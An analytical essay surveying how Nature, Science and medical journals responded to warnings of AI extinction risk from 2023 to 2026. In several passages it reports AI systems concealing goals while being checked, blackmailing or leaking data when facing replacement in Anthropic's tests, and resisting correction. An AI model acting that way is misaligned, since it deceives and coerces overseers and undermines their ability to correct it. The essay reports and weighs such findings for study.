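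Science has not taken a position on existential risk as a journal, as Nature did in June 2023. It has published both Thorp's scepticism and Cohen's case for a ban, and readers have to judge each by its author and argument. One drawback of this arrangement is that nobody at the journal had to say whether the warnings were right. But it also meant that no editorial committed Science as a whole to a dismissal it might later have to defend.

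### What became of the proposals

The day after Science published Bengio's paper, 16 AI companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish rules for managing severe risks. The rules would state which risks the companies considered intolerable and what they would do if a model came near them. Bengio and his co-authors had wanted companies to make "if-then" commitments until regulation was ready, and had also asked for independent scrutiny. The Seoul promises resemble those commitments, but the companies set the thresholds themselves.

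Some of the paper's other ideas have partly become law. EU rules for the most powerful models took effect in 2025. That September, California passed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and that protects whistleblowers. Many people had made similar proposals, so the timing does not show that the paper caused either law. Neither law requires developers to prove that a model is safe before training it, which was the paper's central proposal.

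The call for a third of research budgets had a poor precedent. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team in May 2024, the month the paper came out.

Governments also lost interest for a time. The international meetings of 2023 and 2024 focused on safety, but Brookings reports that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit of 2025. Cohen's proposed ban fared worst. Companies have since made reinforcement learning central to training their best models, and they sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

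## Medical and specialist journals

On 9 May 2023, three weeks before the extinction statement, BMJ Global Health published an article in which five doctors and public health experts asked for a halt to the kind of AI they considered most dangerous. Two of the five held senior posts in International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), which won the Nobel Peace Prize for its campaign against the Cold War arms race. Doctors in this tradition see nuclear war, and more recently climate change, as something to prevent, because no health service could cope with the casualties.

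### A halt to self-improving AI

*Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) begins by describing three ways in which the misuse of narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, threatens health.

The first threat is control and manipulation, because governments and political campaigns can use personal data to steer voters and watch citizens. The authors' examples, given in the publisher's press release, BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, include elections in Kenya, the United States and France, and China's social credit system. At least 75 other countries were expanding AI surveillance. The second threat is autonomous weapons, which would find and attack people without human supervision. Armies could mount them on cheap drones that kill "at an industrial scale". The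 third is unemployment, which often goes with poor health. The authors cite estimates that AI will eliminate tens to hundreds of millions of jobs within a decade.

Federspiel and colleagues treated self-improving AGI as a separate category, a threat to humanity's existence, and wanted a moratorium on developing it until effective regulation was in place. This moratorium was narrower than the one in the pause letter, which covered every system more powerful than GPT-4, but it had no six-month limit. They also asked the medical community for "evidence-based advocacy" rooted in the precautionary principle. That combination is awkward because the precautionary principle means acting before there are good studies, which evidence-based medicine requires.

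The paper could draw on medical research when it discussed unemployment, but doctors have no special knowledge of self-improving machines. Its comparison with nuclear weapons is weak for the same reason. The doctors who campaigned against the bomb had the medical records of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but there are no victims of AGI to examine.

News coverage was imprecise about both what the authors wanted and what kind of article they had written. BMJ Group's own headline said they were calling for a halt to "AI R&D" in general. The Irish Times' *AI poses risk to health of millions and could cause social division* (2023) correctly limited the demand to AGI, but its headline called the article an open letter. It was a signed opinion piece that outside experts had reviewed, and BMJ Group labelled it analysis and opinion. Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023) likened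 the threat to nuclear weapons in the 1980s and connected the article with Hinton's departure from Google.

### The hare and the falling fruit

Eleven months later, another BMJ Group title, the Journal of Medical Ethics, published an article arguing the opposite. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) compare the warnings to a Buddhist tale in which a ripe fruit falls on a hare, which concludes that the earth is coming to an end and starts a stampede. This is also a signed article. The journal did not commission it, and outside experts reviewed it.

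They first argue that the technology executives who give these warnings profit from AI, so relying on them for ethical guidance creates a conflict of interest. They cite a Stanford report as showing that writers with industry ties produced 71% more publications on AI ethics than academics did. That figure covers all of AI ethics, so it doesn't show that industry is behind the talk of extinction. In the University of Washington press release *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker said more directly that most people in the technology industry need not fear that a prejudiced algorithm will cost them a job or a bank loan. In the same release, she praised a new research partnership between her university and one in Japan, in which Amazon and Nvidia were investing.

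In drug trials and the tobacco industry, people usually worry that a conflict of interest will lead a company to play down a danger rather than exaggerate it.

Jecker and colleagues trace much of the remaining alarm to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible, and to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. They object that the leading longtermists are too similar to one another to speak for all humanity. They also think longtermists undervalue ties of family and community in their calculations. The African ethic of *ubuntu*, for example, allows some partiality towards people who are alive now. They add that if AI ended humanity, it would not have wronged the people who never came to exist.

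Extinction would harm the eight billion people alive today, so a reader can reject longtermism entirely and still fear it. Charles Jones gave future generations no weight in his main calculation, and it still supported heavy spending on safety.

The authors then assume that nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections are at least as likely as AI to threaten humanity's existence, and they find it inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about the other dangers. They give no estimates to support the assumption, and governments could remove the inconsistency by doing more about the other dangers. They also complain that most discussions of extinction by AI leave these dangers out, but the extinction statement, which they quote, mentions pandemics and nuclear war.

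Jecker and colleagues make a stronger point about the benefits a pause could delay. AI helped researchers find two new antibiotics, halicin in 2020 and abaucin in 2023, that kill bacteria resistant to existing drugs. If a pause delays the next one, some patients will die who might have lived. The moratorium proposed in BMJ Global Health would have exempted narrow systems like those used to find these drugs. Jecker and colleagues reply that it may be impossible in practice to tell which research is dangerous.

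### Present patients

Several of the harms that Jecker and colleagues most want to bring back into view are medical. In a preliminary study, GPT-4 recommended different diagnoses and treatments depending on a patient's race or gender. When someone asked the model how it had learned so much about metformin, a diabetes drug, it claimed to have a master's degree in public health and relatives with the disease. Patients in poor countries may be missing from training data altogether. The average household in Mozambique, where about 90% of people lack internet access, generates no digital data, so systems trained on such data will reflect other people's needs.

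Few people who fear extinction would deny any of this. The disputed claim is that their warnings push such cases aside, and here the paper has little evidence. The authors cite Nature's 2023 poll of 1,600 scientists, in which 58% said that AI tools can entrench bias and 55% that they could make fraud easier. But the poll was about the use of AI in science. The figures they quote describe worries about research tools and don't reveal what the scientists thought about extinction. (The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, published a year later, did not find consistent evidence of distraction among the public.)

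A more practical passage borrows a formula from disaster planning:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

A safety culture in laboratories reduces the hazard, building safety into systems early reduces exposure, and preparing for crises reduces vulnerability. Halving all three would cut the risk to an eighth. Hospitals can use this approach for a cyberattack or an AI-assisted epidemic, whatever their staff believe about superintelligence. It is less useful against a machine that defeats every attempt to control it, because no preparation would make people much less vulnerable to that.

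The paper's conclusion is milder than the post publicising it on the journal's blog. It includes a table that advises readers to take seriously an autonomous AI able to wipe out humanity, without assuming that longtermism is the right response. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) leave out this concession in the post, *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, and ask, "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?"

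The paper by Jecker and colleagues closes with the lion who stops the stampede by telling the animals not to be afraid. In the traditional tale, the lion first takes the hare back to the tree to see what fell, a step the paper omits. Jecker and colleagues note that forecasters have no record of past cases, but they do not examine the argument that a capable system with a slightly wrong goal would resist correction.

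### The commentaries

The journal published the paper in its December 2024 issue with several commentaries. In *A Sleight of Hand*, Tumilty (2024) used the same conjuring image as Nature's editors. She argued that longtermists weigh an endless number of future people against those alive now, so that abstract and uncertain benefits outweigh concrete harms, and that the result often serves their own status and profits. This is a fair objection to some philosophers, but Bengio and his co-authors made no such calculation in Science. Ye (2024), in *Address health inequities among human beings is an ethical matter of urgency*, gave priority to health inequities, whether or not anyone builds more powerful AI.

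Another group of commentators noted that society has not put money or effort into preventing extinction to match the attention it gets, a point Jecker and colleagues had overlooked. They suggested that ethicists should use public interest in extinction to interest people in AI ethics more widely. If they are right, extinction has drawn media attention away from work on biased algorithms but has not necessarily reduced its funding.

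In the same issue, Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024) looked for a compromise in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*. They wanted a "multigenerational bioethics" that considers future risks and present needs together and draws on several ethical traditions. Their article ran before the commentaries, where journals often print editorials, but it is safest to read it as their own view rather than the journal's. Jecker and her co-authors were not persuaded, judging by the title of their closing reply, *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)* (2024).

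Richard Armitage, a family doctor at the University of Nottingham, complained in a May 2025 essay, *Artificial general intelligence*, that health professionals had paid "almost no regard" to the threat from AGI. That September, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, he repeated that the harms of existing systems had received far more attention. This is his impression, not a count, and there are exceptions. Faerron Guzmán (2024), in *Global health in the age of AI*, a signed opinion article in PLOS Global Public Health, accepted that AI carries existential risks and concluded that the global health community should help shape the technology and protect vulnerable people in particular. *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, in the Singapore Medical Journal, also calls AI an existential threat, but considers a murderer using it to make a biological weapon more plausible than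 a machine becoming self-aware.

### An editor who distrusts longtermists

In August 2025, the American Medical Association's AMA Journal of Ethics devoted an entire issue to human extinction. Devin Kellis introduced it in *Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), a signed editorial in the "From the Editor" column. The editorial carries a notice that its opinions are not necessarily the association's.

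Kellis considers human extinction a proper subject for medicine, because threats to humanity are real and neglected and health professionals have the moral and social authority to help society deal with them. Kellis takes International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) as the model, and recalls a 1991 suggestion in the BMJ that the group should extend its work to everything that compromises "global security".

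The editorial mentions emerging technologies among the threats that scholars of existential risk study, but doesn't name AI. Kellis is mainly concerned with those scholars' motives. Some of them, Kellis writes, want to prevent extinction so that "superior" posthumans can one day colonise space, not to protect vulnerable people today. Kellis traces this ambition through transhumanism, the movement to enhance the human species, to early twentieth-century eugenics, and asks health care to oppose the harms that come with it.

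Doctors are therefore advised both to work urgently against extinction and to distrust many of the people who study it, which are hard to do together. The history is a good reason to be careful about which future those people are trying to protect, but it is not evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

*Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), the contents list for the AMA Journal of Ethics issue, also lists articles on nuclear war, a legal right to protection from environmental threats, and whether "extinction medicine" should be a specialty. KevinMD's *Medical ethics and AI* reports that the journal closed that December.

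### What medicine can test

Medical journals also approach AI as something doctors use on patients. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus and Khera, 2025), which is a report in JAMA and not an editorial, covers a meeting about how to develop, evaluate, regulate and monitor AI in health care. Its examples include software that screens for eye damage from diabetes and software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

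Medicine has good methods for testing AI products such as sepsis alerts. A hospital can use an alert on half its wards, count the deaths on both halves and switch the alert off if patients do worse. This works because any harm shows up while few people are exposed, and because doctors can stop. The risk of extinction can't be tested this way, since there would be no comparison group and no second attempt. A reader who accepts only evidence from trials will therefore find little to assess in a warning about extinction, though one trained in prevention may think that prevention means acting without waiting for a trial.

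Brandon Westover, a neurologist, and Alek Westover (2025) try to apply clinical thinking to extinction from AI in *General AI May Revolutionize Neurology—Or It Might Be Bad*, a signed opinion article in JAMA Neurology. They cite a survey in which half the AI experts put the risk of losing control of AI at 10% or more. In medicine, they write, a 10% chance of fatal complications would rule out all but the most beneficial treatments.

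The analogy is vivid but incomplete. Surgeons sometimes accept such odds when the patient would otherwise die, and people who expect AI to cure most diseases may think its risks are similarly justified. The greater difference is that a patient can refuse an operation, while most of the people whom a runaway AI would kill have no say in whether anyone builds it.

The Westovers explain the technical problem with examples familiar to neurologists. An AI told to improve life for people with Parkinson's disease might keep raising their dopamine treatment to control their movements, and so change their personalities. An AI in intensive care could stop seizures by sedating patients too heavily. A system that had learned to cut costs might hide this while doctors were checking its work and act on it once they trusted it. The Westovers admit that doctors could probably catch the first two mistakes,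 but they expect correction to become much harder if a system is far more intelligent than its supervisors.

The Westovers propose safety committees in hospitals, training for young neurologists, and sections of neurology journals for research on the clinical risks of general AI. They offer ethics boards, drug approval and the monitoring of products after sale as models for regulation. Nature's editors had also compared AI with drugs, but the Westovers, unlike them, want companies to submit a safety assessment for independent review before development begins. Reviewers of a new drug can look at animal studies before people take it. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a test on a weaker model, which may not show whether a stronger one would hide its goals.

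## Nature's editorials from 2024 to 2026 on human-level AI and international rules

Between the summers of 2023 and 2026, Nature's editors wrote at least 13 more editorials on AI or the companies that build it. They didn't use any of these headlines to ask people to stop talking about doomsday, and in December 2025 they mentioned, in one sentence, researchers who think superintelligence could destroy humanity. But they showed no sign of taking back what they wrote in June 2023, and they mostly asked for the same regulation and outside scrutiny as they had then.

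### Summits, laws and trust

In the week of the Bletchley Park summit, the editors published "Why the UK-led global AI summit is missing the point". According to the contents list for that issue, Nature's *Volume 623 Number 7985* (2023), they argued that regulation is vital to protect people from harm and may also speed up innovation, and that the discussion should include researchers from many fields. They had asked for a more varied guest list in June, so the editorial largely repeated that complaint and added innovation as another reason to regulate.

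That further reason is plausible for some products. A hospital may be more willing to buy diagnostic software after an independent check. The reason is less plausible for rules meant to slow or forbid something, such as the ban on long-term planning agents that Cohen and colleagues later proposed in Science.

Two other editorials that autumn dealt with everyday uses of AI. Nature's *Volume 622 Number 7982* (2023) called for independent checks and clinical trials to confirm that AI speeds up drug discovery. Nature's *Volume 623 Number 7987* (2023) advised teachers to bring ChatGPT into the classroom and teach both its faults and its benefits, since students were using it anyway.

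In January 2024, Nature's *There are holes in Europe's AI Act* (2024) urged scientists to help fill some big gaps. The EU had promised them a "front-row seat" while it worked out how to regulate AI, and the editors worried that they might not take it. The previous June, the editors had complained that company executives dominated the conversation about regulation. The summary doesn't mention extinction, but scientists who took part would have had trouble avoiding the subject, because loss of control is among the systemic risks in the Act's preamble.

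*Why scientists trust AI too much*, Nature's March 2024 editorial, was about researchers who see "superhuman qualities" in AI. The editors feared that scientists would believe in abilities the machines did not have, which is almost the reverse of Hinton's fear of machines that really are more capable than people. The two dangers can still overlap, because a laboratory that stops checking its software's results has taken a small step towards the gradual handover of control that Bengio and his co-authors described.

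### Human-level AI

Nature's editorial *More-powerful AI is coming. Academia and industry must oversee it* (12 December 2024) discusses artificial general intelligence. According to the summary under its headline, AI companies want to give machines human-level intelligence, and "the safest and best results" will come when university and company scientists oversee the work together.

The editors described how AI had developed, according to *Academia must be involved in development of AGI*, a notice from the Canadian higher-education news service Academica. They also gave examples of university teams studying questions relevant to AGI, including one at the Université de Montréal. (Bengio teaches there, but Academica doesn't name the team.) They wanted governments and research funders to join the universities and companies, because "humanity needs to bring all knowledge to bear" on making AI's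 applications robust and reducing its risks.

Eighteen months earlier, a headline in the same journal had described the most powerful AI as a matter for "tomorrow". In the new headline, the editors predicted fairly confidently that more powerful machines were coming, though not that they would match people. That prediction has turned out to be right. By 2026 the editors were writing about AI agents that speed up the search for new medicines.

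Neither the summary nor Academica's account mentions extinction or loss of control. Academica quotes the editors as wanting people to reduce the risks "as much as possible", which sets no limit on how much risk may remain. In Science that May, Bengio and his co-authors had asked for a stricter standard, a safety case showing that the risk stays within acceptable limits. The difference matters little for a chatbot that gives poor travel advice, because its developers can keep improving it after release. But a system that might escape control could still be far too dangerous after everyone has reduced the risk as much as possible, and the right decision would then be not to build it.

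In 2023, Nature's editors asked only for tests before release. They later wanted scientists to take part in developing AGI, which would involve them earlier, while a system is still in training. This is closer to the early access for outside auditors that Bengio and his co-authors wanted.

Nature's editorials arguably went backwards on independence. The regulators they had imagined in 2023 would verify a company's data much as drug regulators do, and a drug company has no vote on whether its own product is approved. Overseers drawn partly from the companies would be in a weaker position to refuse approval. The practical excuse for involving the companies is that few universities can afford to train a frontier model, so academics who want to study one need the owner's cooperation. But a company can withdraw that cooperation whenever the academics become inconvenient. To prevent this, governments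 would have to give outsiders a legal right of access, and funders would have to pay for scientists whose careers do not depend on the companies they examine.

Nature had published a similar appeal for cooperation as a signed opinion piece two weeks earlier. In *AI could pose pandemic-scale biosecurity risks. Here's how to make it safer*, Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) urged governments, AI developers and biosecurity experts to work together to stop people from designing dangerous pathogens with AI. Their appeal concerned a specific danger and required specific expertise, which is easier to organise than "all knowledge".

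### What companies should publish

Nature's 2025 editorial "Transparent research: can big tech learn from big pharma?" (volume 643, number 8070) returned to the comparison with medicines. It suggested that society consider making technology companies publish their research, as drug companies must.

This differs from the 2023 proposal, under which companies would give their data to a regulator. Publication lets thousands of scientists look for mistakes, including ones a small agency would miss, but it also informs people who might misuse the results. If a company finds that its model can help design a pathogen, a regulator should know how, but the public should probably know only that the problem exists. A duty to publish would need exceptions for such results, and someone other than the company would have to decide what they cover, because a company could call any embarrassing finding dangerous.

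That September, DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, became the first major large language model (LLM, the technology behind chatbots) to go through peer review at an academic journal. In Nature's *Volume 645 Number 8081* (2025), under the headline "Bring us your LLMs", the editors welcomed this as a step towards transparency. Nature was also the journal that reviewed the model, and it has an interest in receiving such papers.

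Peer review can make a company explain its methods and defend its claims to people it did not choose. But this review came late. DeepSeek had released R1 for anyone to download in January, about eight months before the paper appeared. If the reviewers had found something dangerous, they could have asked for a correction to the paper, but nobody could have recalled the copies already downloaded. Peer review after release is therefore better suited to models that might be biased or unreliable than to models that might cause a catastrophe.

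The week before, in *Volume 645 Number 8080* (2025), Nature's editors had discussed the narrower problem of training AI on synthetic data, which computers generate to imitate real records. They thought this useful for medical research but wanted researchers to recognise the risks.

### China's proposal

Nature's December 2025 editorial, *China is leading the world on AI governance*, is the one that mentions the destruction of humanity. It is mainly about China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which would coordinate AI regulation across borders. The editors thought such a body was "in all countries' interests" and urged other governments to join.

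Nature's editors credited AI with "astounding power" and the potential to speed up science and economic growth. But they thought that the models do not fully understand the world and fail in unpredictable ways. The harms they named were greater inequality, help for criminals, and the spread of false information. They added that "some prominent researchers even argue that superintelligent AI could one day destroy humanity."

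The editors reported this claim without adopting it, and the word "even" marks it as the most extreme item on the list. They had been bolder in 2016, when they wrote in their own voice that the extreme scenario could not be discounted. Still, their treatment of such warnings had changed since 2023, when they dismissed them as fearmongering and attributed them to industry leaders. By 2025 they attributed them to prominent researchers, which is a fairer description of Hinton, Bengio and Russell and meets one of the objections to the 2023 editorial.

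Nature's explanation of the race to build AI had also changed by 2025. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* had blamed competition between nations partly on the "spectre" of an all-powerful machine. Nature's 2025 account described companies in "relentless competition", fears of an economic bubble, and the United States, which has no national AI regulations and expects its companies to police themselves. Commercial pressure and missing rules are a better-supported explanation for the race than talk of extinction.

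(The remark about a bubble suggests that the editors were far from convinced by everything AI companies promise. People can fear both a crash and a superintelligence, but a crash would probably delay the superintelligence.)

An international body is a sensible response to a race, and it partly answers Hinton's objection to a pause, because no leading country loses ground to the others if they all accept the same limits. This works only if the leading countries join, and the editors noted that many of the companies with the most powerful models are American.

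China went ahead with the organisation. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, published on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website The Strategist, reports that 29 countries became founding signatories on 16 July 2026, including Pakistan, Russia, Malaysia and Indonesia. The article calls this an impressive achievement for China but leaves the organisation's future open, noting that China's efforts to lead global governance in other fields have not always succeeded. It also treats the project as a threat, arguing that China already exports its telecoms equipment, drones and smart cars worldwide and that democracies "cannot afford" for it to have the same success with AI.

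Nature's editors and The Strategist disagree more about China than about AI. The editors saw WAICO as a way to coordinate rules that would benefit everyone, while The Strategist argued that whoever founds such an organisation gains influence over how other countries use the technology. Both can be true, and a government worried mainly about extinction might accept some Chinese influence in return for limits that China also obeyed. It would first want to know whether there would be any limits. According to The Strategist, the organisation exists to promote cooperation on developing AI as well as governing it. The International Atomic Energy Agency also both promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites, but it has agreements that let its inspectors in. A body that only shared models and training courses would do nothing to slow an AI race.

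### The year of AI safety

A few weeks later, Nature's editors began 2026 with *This must be the year the world comes together on AI safety* (2026), headlined online as "Let 2026 be the year the world comes together for AI safety". Its title calls for common international rules, and the editorial opens with a count of laws.

Nature took its figures from Stanford University's AI Index Report 2025. Governments worldwide passed at least 30 AI-related laws in 2023 and another 40 in 2024, and US states passed 82 AI-related bills in 2024. East Asia and the Pacific, Europe, and individual US states were the most active, while low-income and lower-middle-income countries did relatively little. The US federal government, by contrast, was cancelling work on AI policy and challenging the states' laws.

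The states' 82 bills are about twice the world total for the same year, so the world total must leave most of them out. The figures also count every law equally, whether it sets up a licensing system for frontier models or is a minor amendment that mentions AI. They are good evidence that legislators have become interested in AI, but they don't measure how much the laws improve safety.

The opening paragraph mentions no particular danger, and it is hard to tell what the editors meant by "AI safety" in the headline. In 2023 many people associated the phrase with those who fear extinction, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini later proposed a much broader sense. Nature's editors could have meant the broad sense and still been comfortable using a phrase they might have avoided three years earlier.

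Two editorials that spring discussed AI as a scientist. In March the journal published a paper on The AI Scientist, a system built to carry out machine-learning research from first idea to finished manuscript. The accompanying editorial, listed in Nature's *Volume 651 Number 8107* (2026), raised questions about how researchers should use AI and about its limits, and called on institutions, funders and publishers to respond. In May the editors argued in "Why AI cannot do good science without humans", listed in Nature's *Volume 653 Number 8115* (2026), that autonomous agents had greatly accelerated drug discovery but still needed people to set hypotheses, run experiments and catch invented results.

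Both editorials come close to the argument for existential risk, because AI that does AI research is the first step in I. J. Good's scenario of runaway self-improvement. Judging by the summaries, the editors treated such systems as a problem for the conduct of science, a natural subject for a journal whose own reviewers will have to read the manuscripts. The May headline is also riskier than the summary beneath it, because "cannot" suggests a more permanent limit, and forecasts about what AI cannot do have often been wrong. The summary lists tasks for which the agents of 2026 needed help.

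Nature's *How to manage AI risks while reaping the benefits* (2026), which appeared online on 25 August, may or may not be an editorial. Its summary credits Europe's lawmakers with "a lot of the heavy lifting" in the worldwide debate over regulation. The announcement gives neither an author nor an article type. The article's identification number begins with the letter and digits that Nature uses for its magazine pages, which rules out a research paper but not news or signed opinion. A library index might not settle the question, because indexes file signed comments such as Pannu's under "Editorial Material" along with true editorials. An author field reading "Anonymous", as the three editorials from 2024 have, would be a better sign. Until someone confirms the type, it is safer not to count the article as the journal's view.

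### Two editorials in 22

Nature publishes one or two editorials a week, on every subject that concerns scientists, so a list of its AI editorials makes AI look more prominent than it is. For a rough correction, I counted the editorials in twelve of the 2026 contents lists on its Japanese website, from Nature's *Volume 649 Number 8097* (2026) in January to Nature's *Volume 659 Number 8142* (2026) in November. Only two of the 22 editorials (9%) are about AI, and they are the two about AI as a scientist. The other ten lists are for issues 8101, 8102, 8103, 8104, 8107, 8115, 8117, 8122, 8127 and 8135.

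Four editorials in the sample were about climate and energy, and another four were about public health. The rest covered subjects from the Hubble telescope to the exclusion of Afghan girls from school. One, in issue 8103, opposed a return to nuclear weapons tests after the New START arms treaty between the United States and Russia had expired. So the editors will write about weapons that could kill millions, although here they based their argument on the known damage that past tests did to health and the environment.

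The sample covers twelve of the 48 issues from number 8095 to number 8142, and they were not chosen at random. It misses the January editorial on AI safety, which was in number 8095. If the other issues were similar, the 48 would contain about 88 editorials, about eight of them on AI. None of the 22 editorials in the sample is mainly about AI's dangers to society. If there were ten such editorials among the 88, a random quarter would miss all ten about one time in twenty, so a monthly campaign is unlikely, but there could still have been a handful. The lists from 2023 and 2025 would not help, because each was found through its AI editorial and would inflate the share.

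Nature can publish research relevant to AI risk in an issue whose editorials don't discuss the subject. The January issue at the start of the sample contained a research paper showing that a language model trained to write unreliable code can begin to behave badly in unrelated tasks. People who worry about loss of control look for this kind of evidence, but the issue's only editorial was about correcting errors in published papers.

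### A change of view, or an old demand?

The table covers the seven editorials about how to oversee AI, rather than how scientists, doctors and teachers should use it. The third column is based on each editorial's headline and its published summary, opening or extracts.

| Date | Subject | Extinction or loss of control | The position of June 2023 | Whose expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | Not mentioned | Repeated in part: regulate, and hear more people | Researchers in many fields |
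| January 2024 | EU's AI Act | Not mentioned | Passed over | Scientists advising the EU |
| December 2024 | Human-level AI | Not mentioned | Passed over | University and company scientists |
| July 2025 | Publishing company research | Not mentioned | Comparison with drug companies repeated | Companies, if made to publish |
| September 2025 | Peer review of AI models | Not mentioned | Passed over | Journals' reviewers |
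| December 2025 | China's proposed organisation | One sentence, attributed to researchers | Dismissal not repeated | Governments, and "prominent researchers" |
| January 2026 | International AI safety | Not mentioned | Passed over | Stanford's AI Index |

The editors may have changed their minds as AI improved. By the end of 2024 they were writing about machines with human-level intelligence, and a year later they repeated the extinction warning without ridiculing it. They also wanted scientists to take part in developing AGI, which makes most sense if they thought something could go wrong before release.

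The other reading is that Nature kept making the same requests and applied them to stronger AI systems. The December 2024 editorial proposes involving university scientists to counter the dominance of company executives, and the December 2025 editorial proposes bringing governments together to address competition between nations. Nearly all of both editorials is consistent with the 2023 editorial.

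Their support for international bodies is not much evidence of fear either, because the editors recommend cooperation on many subjects. In issue 8135 they called for international oversight of brain organoids (small pieces of brain tissue grown in the laboratory), which nobody considers an existential risk. In issue 8102 they urged China and Europe to work together, not compete, on replacing fossil carbon.

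The summaries and extracts of these editorials contain none of the measures that people who take extinction seriously usually want, such as limits on computing power, a way to halt a training run, or proof of safety before a company starts one. Those measures would make little sense if extinction were not a serious risk. Their absence is more telling than what Nature did ask for, because transparency, peer review, a larger role for academics and coordinated rules would all be worth having even if the worst AI could do was spread lies and discriminate against job applicants.

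The second reading therefore fits the editors' demands better, but it doesn't explain the small but real change in tone. The editors probably came to accept extinction as a subject that respectable researchers debate, without changing their advice. Because the editorials are unsigned, the change could also be due to new staff or simply a different writer.

This only partly answers Price and Connelly, who had urged the journal to reconsider. It is an improvement that the editors no longer repeat the dismissal, but if they now think the researchers' claim belongs in a list of harms, it deserves more than a single sentence at the end, because it would be by far the largest harm on the list. They could reply that they have no special ability to judge the claim and that better oversight is useful whoever is right. That is a reasonable defence of the later editorials, but it would also have been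 a good reason not to call the warnings fearmongering in 2023. The editors have not withdrawn that judgement, so other authors can still cite it as Nature's view.

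## The renewed extinction warnings of 2026 in the pages of Nature and Science

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from vast amounts of text, for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In a post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many of them choose milder words for the press. His resignation post had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

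Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate". Paul Christiano, who used to run alignment research at OpenAI and was about to return there in a safety role, wrote that "most people could die". That Saturday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports Amodei's fear that, without more work on safeguards, large groups of AI agents could seize control of the internet within six to twelve months.

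Of these statements, Christiano's is probably the most informative about recent events, because he had become more alarmed. Hinton had already put the risk at 10% to 20%, so his support was no surprise. But Christiano had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term".

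Hubinger's 10% is his own judgement. Axios notes that people inside an AI laboratory can use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while other people hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

### Whether the journals answered

No editorial about these warnings has been found so far in Nature or Science, but the search covered only the contents lists of two issues of Nature and no issues of Science. The two Nature issues, number 8135 from early October and number 8142 from late November, list no editorial on AI. The journal published about a dozen issues between Coxon's resignation and early December. At its usual rate of nearly two editorials an issue, the other ten would contain about 18, and any of them could be a reply. In 2023 the editors wrote four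 weeks after the extinction statement. The same delay this time would have led to roughly issue 8135, so the absence of an editorial there is slightly stronger evidence than its absence from a random issue would be. Science may well have published an editorial by Holden Thorp or a guest.

Medical journals wrote about AI that autumn, though not necessarily about extinction. In *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors*, the Journal of Clinical Investigation and its sister title JCI Insight forbid their editors to use AI tools to assess manuscripts, even on a private computer. The journals make an exception for software that looks for duplicated or manipulated images, which they run only on revised manuscripts and those that editors are thinking of sending back for revision. The policy reflects the same concern for the scientific record that Thorp expresses in most of his editorials.

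Scientific American, a popular magazine and not a journal, covered the affair as news. In Hall's article, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, security experts argue that the incidents already on record warrant tighter oversight, not panic. Someone who feared extinction could agree, since many of the warnings include calls for oversight.

The physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) gave editors the most detailed advice, in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, a signed essay on the scholarly-publishing website Editors Café. Davila Montenegro sees good reasons to investigate catastrophic risks from AI but no basis for telling the public that extinction within four years is established science. Coxon had written "could" in his warning, but Davila Montenegro worries that other people will repeat it as if it gave a definite date.

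For AI to end humanity by 2030, dangerous abilities would have to exist by then, somebody would have to deploy the systems that have them, safeguards would have to fail, and the resulting disaster would have to kill everyone. Each step needs its own argument. Davila Montenegro also warns against multiplying guesses for the separate steps, because the uncertainties may be linked. Suppose three steps each have a probability of one half. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 8. If one cause, such as a reckless race between companies, would bring about either all three or none, the chance is 1 in 2, and a forecaster who overlooked the link would understate the danger by a factor of four.

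The essay is equally careful with two kinds of evidence common in the debate. In June 2025 Anthropic reported tests of 16 models in simulated companies. Some models resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential information when their goals conflicted with the company's or when they faced replacement. The researchers had deliberately restricted the harmless options, so the tests show one way models can fail but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

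The other kind of evidence comes from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long the tasks take human experts. The main figure is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. An agent with an eight-hour figure fails at half of the eight-hour tasks, so the figure does not mean that it can work reliably on its own for eight hours. Progress on this measure is relevant to a forecast of catastrophe, but forecasters still have to explain how the ability would lead to the disaster.

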